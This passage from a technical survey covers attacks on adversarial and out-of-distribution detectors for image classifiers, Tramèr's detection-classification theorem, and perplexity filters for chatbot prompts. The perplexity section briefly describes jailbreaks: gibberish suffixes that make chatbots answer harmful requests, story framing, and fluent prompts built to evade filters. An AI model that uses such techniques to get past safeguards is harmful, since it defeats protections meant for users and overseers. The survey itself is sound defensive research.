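An appendix to the paper reports a stronger test, in which the attacker took 200 steps for each image. USAD detected 44.8% of batches of 50 images. A recent detector that examines images one at a time caught none under the same attack. The extra steps may not be the only reason USAD's detection rate fell from 100% to 44.8%, since this attack also looks for the smallest change that works, and smaller changes leave less to detect. Still, 44.8% is the better guide to how USAD would perform against a determined attacker.

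USAD also needs a fairly high concentration of adversarial images. Against an unaware attacker with a budget of 8/255, it detected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000 when one image in ten was adversarial. When one image in a hundred was adversarial, it flagged 7% of batches of 1,000, hardly more than its false positive rate. Zhou and colleagues calculate that detection requires about four times as much data when the share of adversarial images is halved. The data must include both new images and ordinary images for comparison. They used only 100 ordinary images, which limited how much the larger batches could help.

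Harmless changes caused some extra false alarms. On a newer collection of photographs of the same ten kinds of object, the noise measurement flagged 8% of batches and the spread measurement flagged 10%, compared with the intended 5%. When the thresholds were raised so that each measurement flagged only 1% of these batches, both still detected more than 99% of adversarial batches from an unaware attacker. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with an informed attacker.

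## Why detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detection is not much easier than correct classification if computing time is unlimited. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes up to size ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2. The classifier needs no extra training data, but it may need an infeasible amount of computing.

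Tramèr illustrates the result with two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. The first is a classifier whose designers claim 90% accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255. The second can also reject inputs, and its designers claim 90% at 8/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would doubt the first claim. They would find the second harder to judge, but the theorem shows that the two claims are equivalent apart from computing time.

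### What counts as a failure

Take an ordinary input x with the correct label y, and let d measure the distance between two inputs. A classifier f fails on x at distance ε if

f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

The unchanged input is one of the possible x̂, so misclassifying it also counts as a failure. The robust risk is the share of ordinary inputs on which the classifier fails, and the robust accuracy is the remaining share.

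In Tramèr's definition, a detector is a classifier that can also answer "reject". It fails on x in either of two cases:

- It rejects or misclassifies the unchanged input x.
- It gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε of x, instead of the right label or a rejection.

Without the first condition, a detector that rejected everything would have a perfect score.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

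Given a possibly altered input x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs its label.
3. If there is no such input, the classifier picks a label at random.

Suppose each input is a single number, with a clean picture of a cat at 0 and a clean picture of a dog at 10. A detector labels inputs below 2 "cat" and inputs above 8 "dog", and rejects everything from 2 to 8. It withstands changes of up to 8, because an attacker who moves either picture by that much or less gets the correct label or a rejection.

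The new classifier should therefore withstand changes of up to 4. If the attacker moves the cat to 3.5, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches from −0.5 to 7.5. The only accepted inputs in that range are labeled "cat", so the classifier gives the right answer. If the attacker moves the cat to 4.5, which is beyond the guarantee, the classifier searches from 0.5 to 8.5 and could return either label.

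The example also shows where the factor of two comes from. No classifier can withstand changes of 5, because the attacker could move both the cat and the dog to the midpoint, where the classifier would give them the same label and get one wrong. A detector can reject the midpoint, so it is certain to fail only when the attacker can turn one clean picture into the other, which takes a change of 10.

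To prove the theorem, suppose the new classifier gives a wrong answer for some x̂ within ε/2 of x. This can happen in three ways.

- **The wrong label came from step 1.** The detector itself mislabelled x̂, which is within ε of x, so the detector fails on x.
- **The wrong label came from step 2.** The detector mislabelled some input x′ within ε/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so again the detector fails on x.
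- **The wrong label came from step 3.** The detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. That includes x itself, and rejecting an unchanged input is a failure.

The classifier therefore fails at ε/2 only on inputs where the detector fails at ε. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on ordinary inputs, because it copies every label the detector gives.

The difficulty is the search in step 2. For a neural network that takes images, there are a vast number of possible inputs to search, and no known method is sure to find an accepted one in a reasonable time.

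### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Engineers use the same reasoning to protect messages from noise. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver detects the error because the result is not a valid message. The receiver can also correct a single flip by choosing the nearest valid message, so 010 becomes 000. But two flips could turn 000 into 011, which the receiver would wrongly correct to 111.

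An error-correcting code that detects a given number of errors can generally correct half as many. In Tramèr's version of this result, ordinary images correspond to valid messages, and the attacker's changes correspond to noise.

Because the theorem covers slow classifiers as well as fast ones, a limit that applies to every possible classifier also applies to detectors at twice the distance. For example, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that on certain tasks, high accuracy on ordinary inputs forces a classifier to have a high robust risk. Detectors for those tasks face the same trade-off. (The paper gives half the distance for this result, but its theorem implies twice the distance.)

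### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse of the theorem also holds. A defender with a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 can build a detector that withstands changes up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier's label changes anywhere within ε/2 of it, and otherwise outputs that label.

Suppose an attacker moves x by ε to x̂ and the detector accepts a wrong label there. The classifier must then give that wrong label everywhere within ε/2 of x̂, including at the midpoint between x̂ and x. That midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x.

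The detector rejects every ordinary image that lies within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently, so its accuracy on ordinary images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. If a classifier correctly labels 94% of ordinary images but only 74% under attack, the detector answers correctly on only 74% of ordinary images.

Searching an image's whole neighbourhood is as impractical here as in the first construction. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a limit on how quickly the classifier's scores can change. Suppose no permitted attack can shift the difference between two classes' scores by more than 5. If the correct class led by 3 before the attack, the wrong class can lead by at most 2 afterwards. The defender doesn't know the original lead, so the safe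 rule is to reject any image whose top class leads by 5 or less.

This rule also rejects ordinary images with small leads. For standard networks, the limits that researchers can prove are too loose to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a limit for each image. As a result, only some detections carry a guarantee. Even with these estimates, one version of their detector rejected 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images when the total change could be up to 0.5. Adversarial training made the underlying classifier more robust and, as the converse would suggest, improved the detector, which then rejected 32.2% of ordinary images and still caught at least 99% of attacks.

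### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he calculated a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false positive rate − miss rate − error rate on ordinary images

For example, Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector with a false positive rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and an error rate of 5% against an attacker allowed a total change of 4.0. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, they also imply that a classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at a total change of 2.0, where the best known classifier reached 10%.

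The table shows six other detectors, including ones by David Miller, Kimin Lee, Yingzhen Li and their colleagues.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy its results imply | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in total | 75% | 30% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| Li | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per pixel | 80% | 44% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | 76% | 30% |
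| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 in total | 43% | 36% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than any then known, yet none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The most likely explanation is that the tests were too weak, because most designers had tried only fixed attacks that did not account for the detector.

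Three of the 12 implied classifiers were only 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier Tramèr compared them with, so "far beyond the state of the art" is too strong a description of those three. He also used the same few classifiers for comparison at many different budgets, and a classifier trained for a larger budget might have done better at that budget.

Raghuram and colleagues also reported good results on MNIST at a total change of 8.9, which is impossible regardless of computing power. That change is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. In the number-line example, it would let the attacker move the cat all the way to the dog.

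A detector that passes the check may still be weak. Kevin Roth's detector passed because its results were modest, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero with an adaptive attack.

The results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof, fit the theorem closely. Huan Zhang and colleagues' classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. The theorem's converse therefore implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255, and Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a fast one with a proven 37%. At 16/255, their detector had 32%, compared with 33% for the classifier at 8/255. Tramèr cautions that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because extra computing clearly helps with certification. Given unlimited time, a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every permitted change.

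### Could a slow classifier be much more robust?

The check assumes that slow classifiers can't be far more robust than fast ones, which the theorem doesn't prove. If they can be, a detector might be as good as its designers report. Tramèr thinks this unlikely because robustness seems to depend more on data than on computing. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that for one artificial task, a robust classifier needs more data than an ordinary one, however much computing it uses. Adversarial training can also reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty lies in generalising to new ones.

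Later progress complicates this argument. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used 300 million synthetic images in training. The leaderboard does not count these as extra data, so computing may partly substitute for data. However, Tramèr's construction uses its additional computing only after training, when it classifies an input. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, cite tests by Francesco Croce and colleagues of defences that also do extra work on each input. None of these defences improved on fixed classifiers under adaptive attack.

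### The comparison with today's classifiers

In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, published in 2024, had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images. The best robust accuracy in 2021 was about 66.6%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher record of 75.28%, but the leaderboard lists that model at 73.10% under a stronger attack. A defence that uses randomness reached 76.63% in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but under a different test, so that figure is not directly comparable with the others.

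By Tramèr's theorem, a detector with more than 73.71% robust accuracy at 16/255 would now imply a classifier that breaks the current robustness record. The results for the Lee and Li detectors still look implausible because they imply classifiers with at least 80% robust accuracy at 10/255 and 13/255, and no classifier on the leaderboard reaches 80% even at 8/255.

Claims about detectors at 8/255 are harder to judge because they should be compared with classifiers at 4/255, which this leaderboard does not rank. The leading classifier's robust accuracy at 4/255 must lie between its 73.71% at 8/255 and its 93.68% on unchanged images. A claim of 80% for a detector would have seemed slightly too high in 2021 but may be plausible now.

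Readers also need to check how a paper defines robust accuracy. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that adding a detector raised a classifier's robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% under an adaptive attack. This measure counts it as a success whenever the classifier is right or the detector raises an alarm. It does not subtract false alarms on ordinary images, which anyone applying the theorem would have to do first.

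### What the theorem leaves open

The proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, but some attacks have no natural measure that does. An adversarial patch, for example, is a block of altered pixels, and researchers usually measure its size by the number of pixels it contains. Two small patches in opposite corners of an image are each a small change, but a single patch that covers both must cover nearly the whole image. This violates the triangle inequality, so the second case of the proof no longer works.

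The theorem also applies only to altered versions of inputs that have a correct label. A photograph of a truck is not any digit, so a classifier constructed for digits has no correct label to recover. The theorem therefore sets no limit on out-of-distribution detectors.

Robust risk is also calculated using the worst possible change to an input, whether or not a real attacker could find it. A detector with high robust risk may still stop attackers who lack the information or computing power to find the inputs that evade it. Designers could use cryptography to make those inputs hard to find, and the theorem does not rule out a fast detector for a task where every robust classifier is slow.

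Access to the test inputs can change the limits too. In *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the defender sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before fixing the model, and can also reject inputs. The paper uses Tramèr's converse to show that, in theory, adding rejection lets such a defender tolerate changes three times as large. The guarantee is incomplete because the method may fail to find a suitable model. A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255. This is below the 79% that classifiers had already achieved at 4/255, so the result passes Tramèr's check.

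### Detecting an attack and answering correctly anyway

Gluch and Goldwasser compare detection with mitigation, which means giving a correct answer despite the attack. In their setting, the defender trains and publishes a model, and the attacker then chooses any inputs, however far they are from ordinary ones. A detector must flag any input that the published model gets wrong. A mitigator may compute a new answer, and must either get it right or flag the input.

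For classification, a defender who can either detect adversarial examples or mitigate them, meaning classify them correctly, can provably do the other too without much more data or computing. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the mitigator's answer with the published model's and flags the input if they differ. This works because each input has only one correct label, so at least one of two different answers must be wrong.

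The method fails for tasks such as writing text, where two good answers may be completely different, so a disagreement does not reveal an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task of this kind in which mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible if certain cryptographic tools exist. The mitigator needs only about √K new examples, where K is the number used to train the original model, but no efficient detector works even with many more than K.

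Their result for classification is efficient and Tramèr's is not, but the two results prove different things. A mitigator may still flag inputs, so a detector becomes one by returning the published model's answers along with its own flags. Tramèr's classifier has to classify every input. He left open whether such a classifier could be built efficiently from a detector, and thought it implausible with his method.

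## Out-of-distribution detectors under attack

Tramèr's theorem sets no limit on out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, so most evidence about their security comes from experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers train a classifier on one set of images, such as CIFAR-10, and a detector has to flag images from other sources that show things the classifier has no class for. The researchers then alter some of the images slightly and check whether the detector can still tell the two kinds apart. Most detectors that did very well on unaltered images have failed this test.

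### Four scores

A classifier first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the K logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the classifier's largest softmax probability as its score and flags an image if the score is low. With three classes, an image with logits of 4, 1 and 1 scores 0.91, while one with logits of 2, 1 and 1 scores 0.58. The detector relies on the classifier having low confidence on images unlike its training data. But the classifier is trained only to separate its own classes, and this doesn't require low confidence on anything else. If an attacker finds a small change to the second image that raises its first logit by 2, its score also becomes 0.91.

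ODIN, by Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant, modifies this score in two ways. It first divides every logit by a large number T, called the temperature. Ordinary softmax probabilities bunch up near 1 once one logit is well ahead, which makes very confident answers hard to tell apart. With a high temperature, the score is approximately

(1/K) × (1 + (largest logit − average logit) / T)

so it ranks images by how far the top logit stands above the average.

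ODIN also nudges every pixel by a tiny amount η in whichever direction raises the score, then scores the result. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a temperature of 1,000 and a nudge of about a third of one colour step out of 255 in its CIFAR-10 tests. ODIN assumes that the nudge raises the scores of ordinary images more than those of foreign images. But the nudge is a single small step of gradient descent, and an attacker can take many such steps on a foreign image beforehand, changing its pixels much more than ODIN does.

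The energy score, by Weitang Liu and colleagues, uses the logits without turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it measures familiarity as

log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

which is the negative of a quantity called the energy. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 1 and 1 give the same probability as logits of 14, 11 and 11. The energy score separates them, at 4.1 and 14.1. It assumes that foreign images produce low logits overall. Because the largest logit dominates the sum, the attacker only needs to raise one of them.

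Kimin Lee and colleagues' detector looks inside the network instead of at its answer. It takes the features z that the classifier computes for an image and measures their Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class:

distance = smallest value over all classes k of (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average of the features for class k, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how features normally vary within a class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to that variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A 10-unit deviation in the first feature adds 1 to the distance, and the same deviation in the second adds 100.

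This detector relies on foreign images having features far from those of every class. But the network reduces thousands of colour values to far fewer features, so two very different images can have nearly the same features. An attacker can calculate which pixel changes move a foreign image's features towards a class average, and then make those changes. Like the likelihood detectors that flag only low densities, the detector never flags an image for being too close to a class average.

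### Attacking the detector or only the classifier

An attacker can alter an image unlike the training data so that the detector accepts it, or alter an image that resembles the training data so that the detector rejects it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a car might mistake an altered mailbox for a stop sign, or reject an altered stop sign as unfamiliar and fail to stop.

Some evaluators have instead altered ordinary images to fool the classifier, then checked whether the detector still worked. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, show why this test makes detectors look more robust than they are. They tested OSAD, a defence by Rui Shao and colleagues, who had evaluated it this way. Without an attack, OSAD's AUROC was 0.827.

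| What the attack tried to fool | Classifier's accuracy | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 41.9% | 0.813 |
| The detector | 77.7% | 0.544 |

The attack on the classifier barely affected the detector, although a change of the same size could bring the detector close to guessing. The two attacks have conflicting goals. To fool a classifier, an attack raises the logit of a wrong class, often until the classifier is very confident, and a detector that relies on confidence then treats the input as familiar. To make the detector reject an ordinary image, the attacker has to make the classifier unsure.

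Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with nine detectors, including their own. They set each threshold to reject 5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and the detectors rejected between 4% and 13% of images altered to fool the classifier. They regard this as correct behaviour, because a slightly altered picture of a horse is still a picture of a horse. The same result would be a failure for a detector of adversarial examples, which is meant to catch those altered images. A detection rate on altered images is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which images the detector should flag.

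### What small changes did to the detectors

Altering an out-of-distribution image so that a classifier labels it with high confidence can also get it past a detector that relies on that confidence. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, altered such images until the classifier confidently assigned them to a randomly chosen class.

The tests covered ODIN and a method by Kimin Lee and colleagues that trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class when it sees artificial foreign images. Both detectors accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and caught about 85% of unaltered foreign images. The table shows the share of altered foreign images that each detector missed.

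| Source of foreign images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Lee's method, 8/255 | Lee's method, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

ODIN's apparent strength against random noise depended on the network. With a different classifier, nearly all the altered noise got through.

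Lee's method never missed more than 47.5% of the adversarial inputs, but this may reflect a weakness in the attack. Even with no limit on the size of the change, Sehwag and colleagues could not get the miss rate close to 100%. They suspected that the model's gradients were uninformative, and Athalye and colleagues list the failure of an unlimited attack as a warning sign of this problem.

Sehwag and colleagues also showed that an attacker may not need access to the model. They altered 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise through repeated queries until a commercial content-moderation service labelled them objectionable. This took about 3,000 queries on average. Someone who uploaded many such images could waste the time of the people who check the service's alarms.

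Chen and colleagues allowed a much smaller change, 1/255, but altered the ordinary images as well as the foreign ones. They measured the share of foreign images that pass when the threshold lets 95% of ordinary images through. They call this the false positive rate, but in this report's terms it is a miss rate.

| Detector (CIFAR-10) | Missed, no attack | Missed, both sets altered | AUROC, both sets altered |
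|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.67% | 99.98% | 0.10 |
| ODIN | 25.76% | 93.45% | 0.28 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.01% | 89.75% | 0.33 |
| ODIN with outlier exposure | 4.17% | 99.02% | 0.34 |

Outlier exposure, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees images from a large, unrelated collection. It gave by far the best results on unmodified images but almost no protection under attack.

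Altering both the ordinary and the foreign images is a harsh test. The threshold has to let through 95% of the altered ordinary images, so altering them loosens it and lets more foreign images pass. An operator would normally set the threshold beforehand, using unaltered images.

An attacker who changes both ordinary and foreign images can reverse a detector's ranking, even if changing either group alone would leave the ranking intact. Suppose ordinary images score between 80 and 100 for familiarity, foreign images score between 0 and 20, and an attacker can move any score by 55 points. If the attacker raises only the foreign scores, they reach 55 to 75, still below every ordinary score. If the attacker lowers only the ordinary scores, they fall to between 25 and 45, still above every foreign score. If the attacker does both, every foreign image scores higher than every ordinary one, and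 the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore report each case separately. At a budget of 8/255, they attacked a Mahalanobis detector built on a vision transformer, a modern type of image network, and averaged the results over eight foreign datasets:

| Images altered | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.995 |
| Foreign images only | 0.495 |
| Ordinary images only | 0.136 |
| Both | 0.000 |

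They consider it more reasonable in practice to alter only one set. On that view, the relevant figure for an attacker trying to get an out-of-distribution image past the detector is 0.495. This is no better than guessing, and the attack took only ten steps.

In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (May 2026), Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio found even lower scores for some standard detectors when only the out-of-distribution images were perturbed. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell to 0.0376 and that of the energy score to 0.0324.

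### Images that people cannot recognise

The attacks so far make changes too small for people to notice. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) instead changes ordinary images so heavily that people can no longer recognise them, while the classifier keeps its original answer. In the paper's main test of detectors on CIFAR-10, the total change was about 12, roughly seven times the most that a budget of 8/255 allows. At about this level, only 9% of answers were right in a trial with five people, while the classifier was right every time, with nearly 100% confidence.

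The attack changes ordinary images until they are so far from the training distribution that a detector of unusual inputs should flag them. Maximum softmax probability and the energy score flagged none of them. The attack keeps the classifier confident in its answer, so it evades confidence-based scores even though it wasn't designed to. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of the images, with a false positive rate of 5%.

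Borji then gave the attacker the usual combined goal, with the Mahalanobis distance as the detector term. With that term's weight λ set to 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%. The classifier still gave the original answer every time, and the images were changed as heavily as before. Larger weights also worked up to about 0.02, above which the classifier no longer always gave the original answer.

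The attack also reduced detection to 0% for a second Mahalanobis detector that the attacker had never seen, which Borji had fitted to different images. Keeping the detector's averages and covariances secret therefore gives little protection. However, both detectors took their features from the same network, and the attacker had full access to it, so the test doesn't establish that the attack would work on an unfamiliar network. Even when they didn't also have to evade a detector, images made for one network kept their label on two others only 50% and 25% of the time.

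One variant, which fits a separate covariance matrix to each class, caught none of the adaptive images once its threshold was set properly. It had initially flagged all of them, but Borji had set that threshold using the same images that the detector was fitted to. At that threshold, the detector also flagged 77% of fresh ordinary images.

### Training on altered outliers

Adversarial training is the best-tested way to make classifiers robust, but it does not automatically protect them against images unlike their training data. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had been adversarially trained only on altered CIFAR-10 images. Using perturbations of size 8/255, they tried to make it choose a particular wrong class, and succeeded with 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 87.9% of random-noise images.

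When Sehwag and colleagues added 5,000 ImageNet pictures to the training data in an extra "background" class, the success rate for attacks starting from ImageNet fell from 44.9% to 7.4%.

ALOE, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, combines adversarial training with outlier exposure. At each training step, it searches for the most damaging permitted change to every ordinary image and every outlier, then adjusts the classifier to reduce

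worst-case error on ordinary images + λ × worst-case departure from equal probabilities on outliers

ALOE trains the classifier to label altered ordinary images correctly and to stay unsure about altered outliers. When ordinary and foreign images were both altered by 1/255, ALOE combined with ODIN missed 41.59% of the foreign images, compared with 99.02% for the best earlier detector. Its miss rate on unaltered images was 4.48%, almost the same as before. The classifier's accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 94.08% to 93.89%, and more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 75.26% to 71.62%.

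The protection weakened quickly as the budget grew. At 4/255, the combination missed 78.46% of foreign images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ALOE for a budget of 8/255 and used it with maximum softmax probability. Its AUROC was 0.843 on untouched images but only 0.538 when the researchers altered the foreign ones.

They argue that a fixed collection of outliers covers too few of the foreign images a detector might meet. Their own method, ATD, therefore trains three parts:

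- A feature extractor, taken from an adversarially trained classifier, turns each image into features that are hard to change.
- A generator invents sets of features and tries to make them pass as those of ordinary images.
- A discriminator learns to separate the features of ordinary images from the invented ones and from those of real outliers. During its training, an attack alters the ordinary images and the real outliers.

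ATD trains a discriminator against a generator that keeps producing new outliers close to whatever the discriminator currently accepts. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.943 without an attack and 0.862 when the out-of-distribution images were altered by up to 8/255. Replacing its robust feature extractor with one from an ordinary classifier lowered the AUROC under attack to 0.147.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) retested these methods with a common training procedure and a 40-step attack. The paper's method, also called HALO, also trains on altered ordinary images and outliers, but penalises any change in the classifier's output when an image is altered. The table gives the average AUROC over the paper's six foreign datasets, for a CIFAR-10 classifier and a budget of 8/255.

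| Method | No attack | Foreign images altered | Ordinary images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| ALOE | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| ATD | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| HALO | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

All three robust methods perform far better than outlier exposure under attack, but worse when there is no attack. A designer who expects only accidental out-of-distribution inputs would be better off with plain outlier exposure.

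ATD did worse here than in its designers' tests. The choice of foreign images probably explains some of the difference, because results varied greatly between datasets. When attackers altered the foreign images, ATD's AUROC was 0.99 on handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 0.60 on CIFAR-100, which closely resembles CIFAR-10. HALO's figures come from its designers, so they may also fall in independent tests.

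Another drawback is the need for outliers. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) criticise ATD for depending on very large outlier datasets and propose a method that needs none. On CIFAR-10, they report an average AUROC 7.47 percentage points higher than ATD's across five kinds of attack and one test without an attack. Their criticism may be overstated, since ATD's only real training outliers were photographs of food, and Sehwag and colleagues saw large gains with 5,000 images. The larger difficulty is that designers have to guess which outliers will resemble the ones an attacker picks.

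Training time is a smaller obstacle. ATD took about five hours to train on one consumer graphics card, plus about nine hours for the feature extractor. Azizmalayeri and colleagues add that certified detectors cannot yet compete with adversarial training at a perturbation size of 8/255.

### Scoring noisy copies of an image

Smoothing takes less computation because it works with an already trained classifier. ROSS, the method of Stoica and colleagues, makes 25 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and calculates an existing OOD score for every copy. It then uses the median of the scores, M, to measure how familiar the image looks overall, and the median absolute deviation, D, to measure how much the scores vary. Stoica and colleagues expect the scores to vary more for OOD images, because the classifier has not learned to behave consistently on them.

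The final score rewards stability, but only for images that already look fairly familiar:

ROSS score = min(M, c) + max(0, M − c) × (1 + λ/D)

The cutoff c is the value that 95% of ordinary images exceed, and the researchers set λ to 0.05. If c is 10, an image with a median of 14 scores 34 when its deviation is 0.01 but only 14.4 when its deviation is 0.5. An image with a median of 8 scores 8 whatever its deviation. Without the cutoff, the formula would also raise the scores of foreign images that the classifier is consistently unsure about.

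At 8/255, with only the foreign images altered, the best version of ROSS had an AUROC of 0.588 on CIFAR-10. Its base score, fDBD, measures how close an image is to the boundaries between classes and had an AUROC of 0.179 by itself. Despite this large improvement, this version still missed 82% of the altered foreign images at a threshold that let 95% of ordinary images through. On CIFAR-100, the best AUROC was 0.447, which is worse than guessing.

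Even these figures may be too favourable, because Stoica and colleagues attacked the base score rather than ROSS itself. They altered the images to fool that score, without the noise, the median or the stability bonus, and then tested ROSS on them. They argue that the base score gives the attacker the clearest gradient, and that averaging the gradient over noisy copies makes it less precise.

An appendix also describes a direct attack on ROSS, using gradients averaged over random noise. This was less effective than the attack on the base score, leaving the AUROC about 3 percentage points higher. But the description is only a few sentences long and doesn't give the number of steps. The attack used a budget of 4/255 and five noisy copies instead of 25. Attacks without access to the model could not reliably lower ROSS's performance within a budget of 8/255.

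An attack on the actual target should do at least as well as an attack on a stand-in, since the attacker can always start from the stand-in's result and improve it. The direct attack did worse, which suggests that it was poorly tuned for the task. ROSS needs a more thorough test, like Athalye and colleagues' attack on a randomised defence, before anyone relies on the 0.588 figure.

The noise also makes ROSS worse at recognising unattacked out-of-distribution images. The table shows the effect for a version built on GEN, a score based on how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities.

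| Noise level (standard deviation) | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, foreign images altered by up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 and describe the loss on untouched images as minimal. That is generous, since the miss rate at the usual threshold rises from 32% at the lowest noise level to 46% at 0.1. The extra computing time is modest, at 11.4 milliseconds per image instead of 9.6, because a graphics card can process the copies together. They present ROSS as a lightweight first line of defence and accept that stronger attacks may require adversarial training.

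### Perplexity filters for prompts

Likelihood scores work on text as well as images. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and estimates the probability of each token from the ones before it. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gives to the n tokens of a prompt, then:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A perplexity filter calculates the perplexity of each prompt before it reaches a chatbot, and blocks the prompt if the perplexity is too high. If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

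Perplexity filters reject prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. Researchers proposed them after automated searches found strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, could make a chatbot answer it. Many of these strings were gibberish with extremely low probability, which the filters catch well. They miss manipulative requests in plain language, such as a harmful question presented as part of a story, because the wording is no more improbable than that of an ordinary prompt.

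Perplexity filters also flag some harmless prompts, since computer code, serial numbers and text in a language the model knows poorly can all have high perplexity. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas tested the idea in 2023, using the small language model GPT-2 to score prompts, and found that false positives were a serious problem for a filter based on perplexity alone. They got better results by training a simple classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length.

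Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If 90 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and ten strange ones have a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 37. A filter can avoid this by scoring short stretches separately, much as Anagram scores parts of a packet. But the perplexity of a short stretch varies more from one harmless prompt to another, so this tends to cause more false alarms. Text with low perplexity can also be atypical, since a single word repeated a hundred times is very easy to predict.

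Attackers who know about a perplexity filter have got past it by searching for attack prompts that also read like ordinary text, although this extra requirement can make the search harder.

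## Inputs that no efficient test can tell apart

A prompt that reads like ordinary text may still differ from it in ways that a better filter would detect. Cryptographers study a stronger kind of disguise, in which two sources of data are vastly different but no practical amount of computing can tell them apart.

### A difference that takes too long to find

A test that compares two sources has a detection rate on one and a false positive rate on the other. The gap between these rates is the test's advantage:

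advantage = |detection rate − false positive rate|

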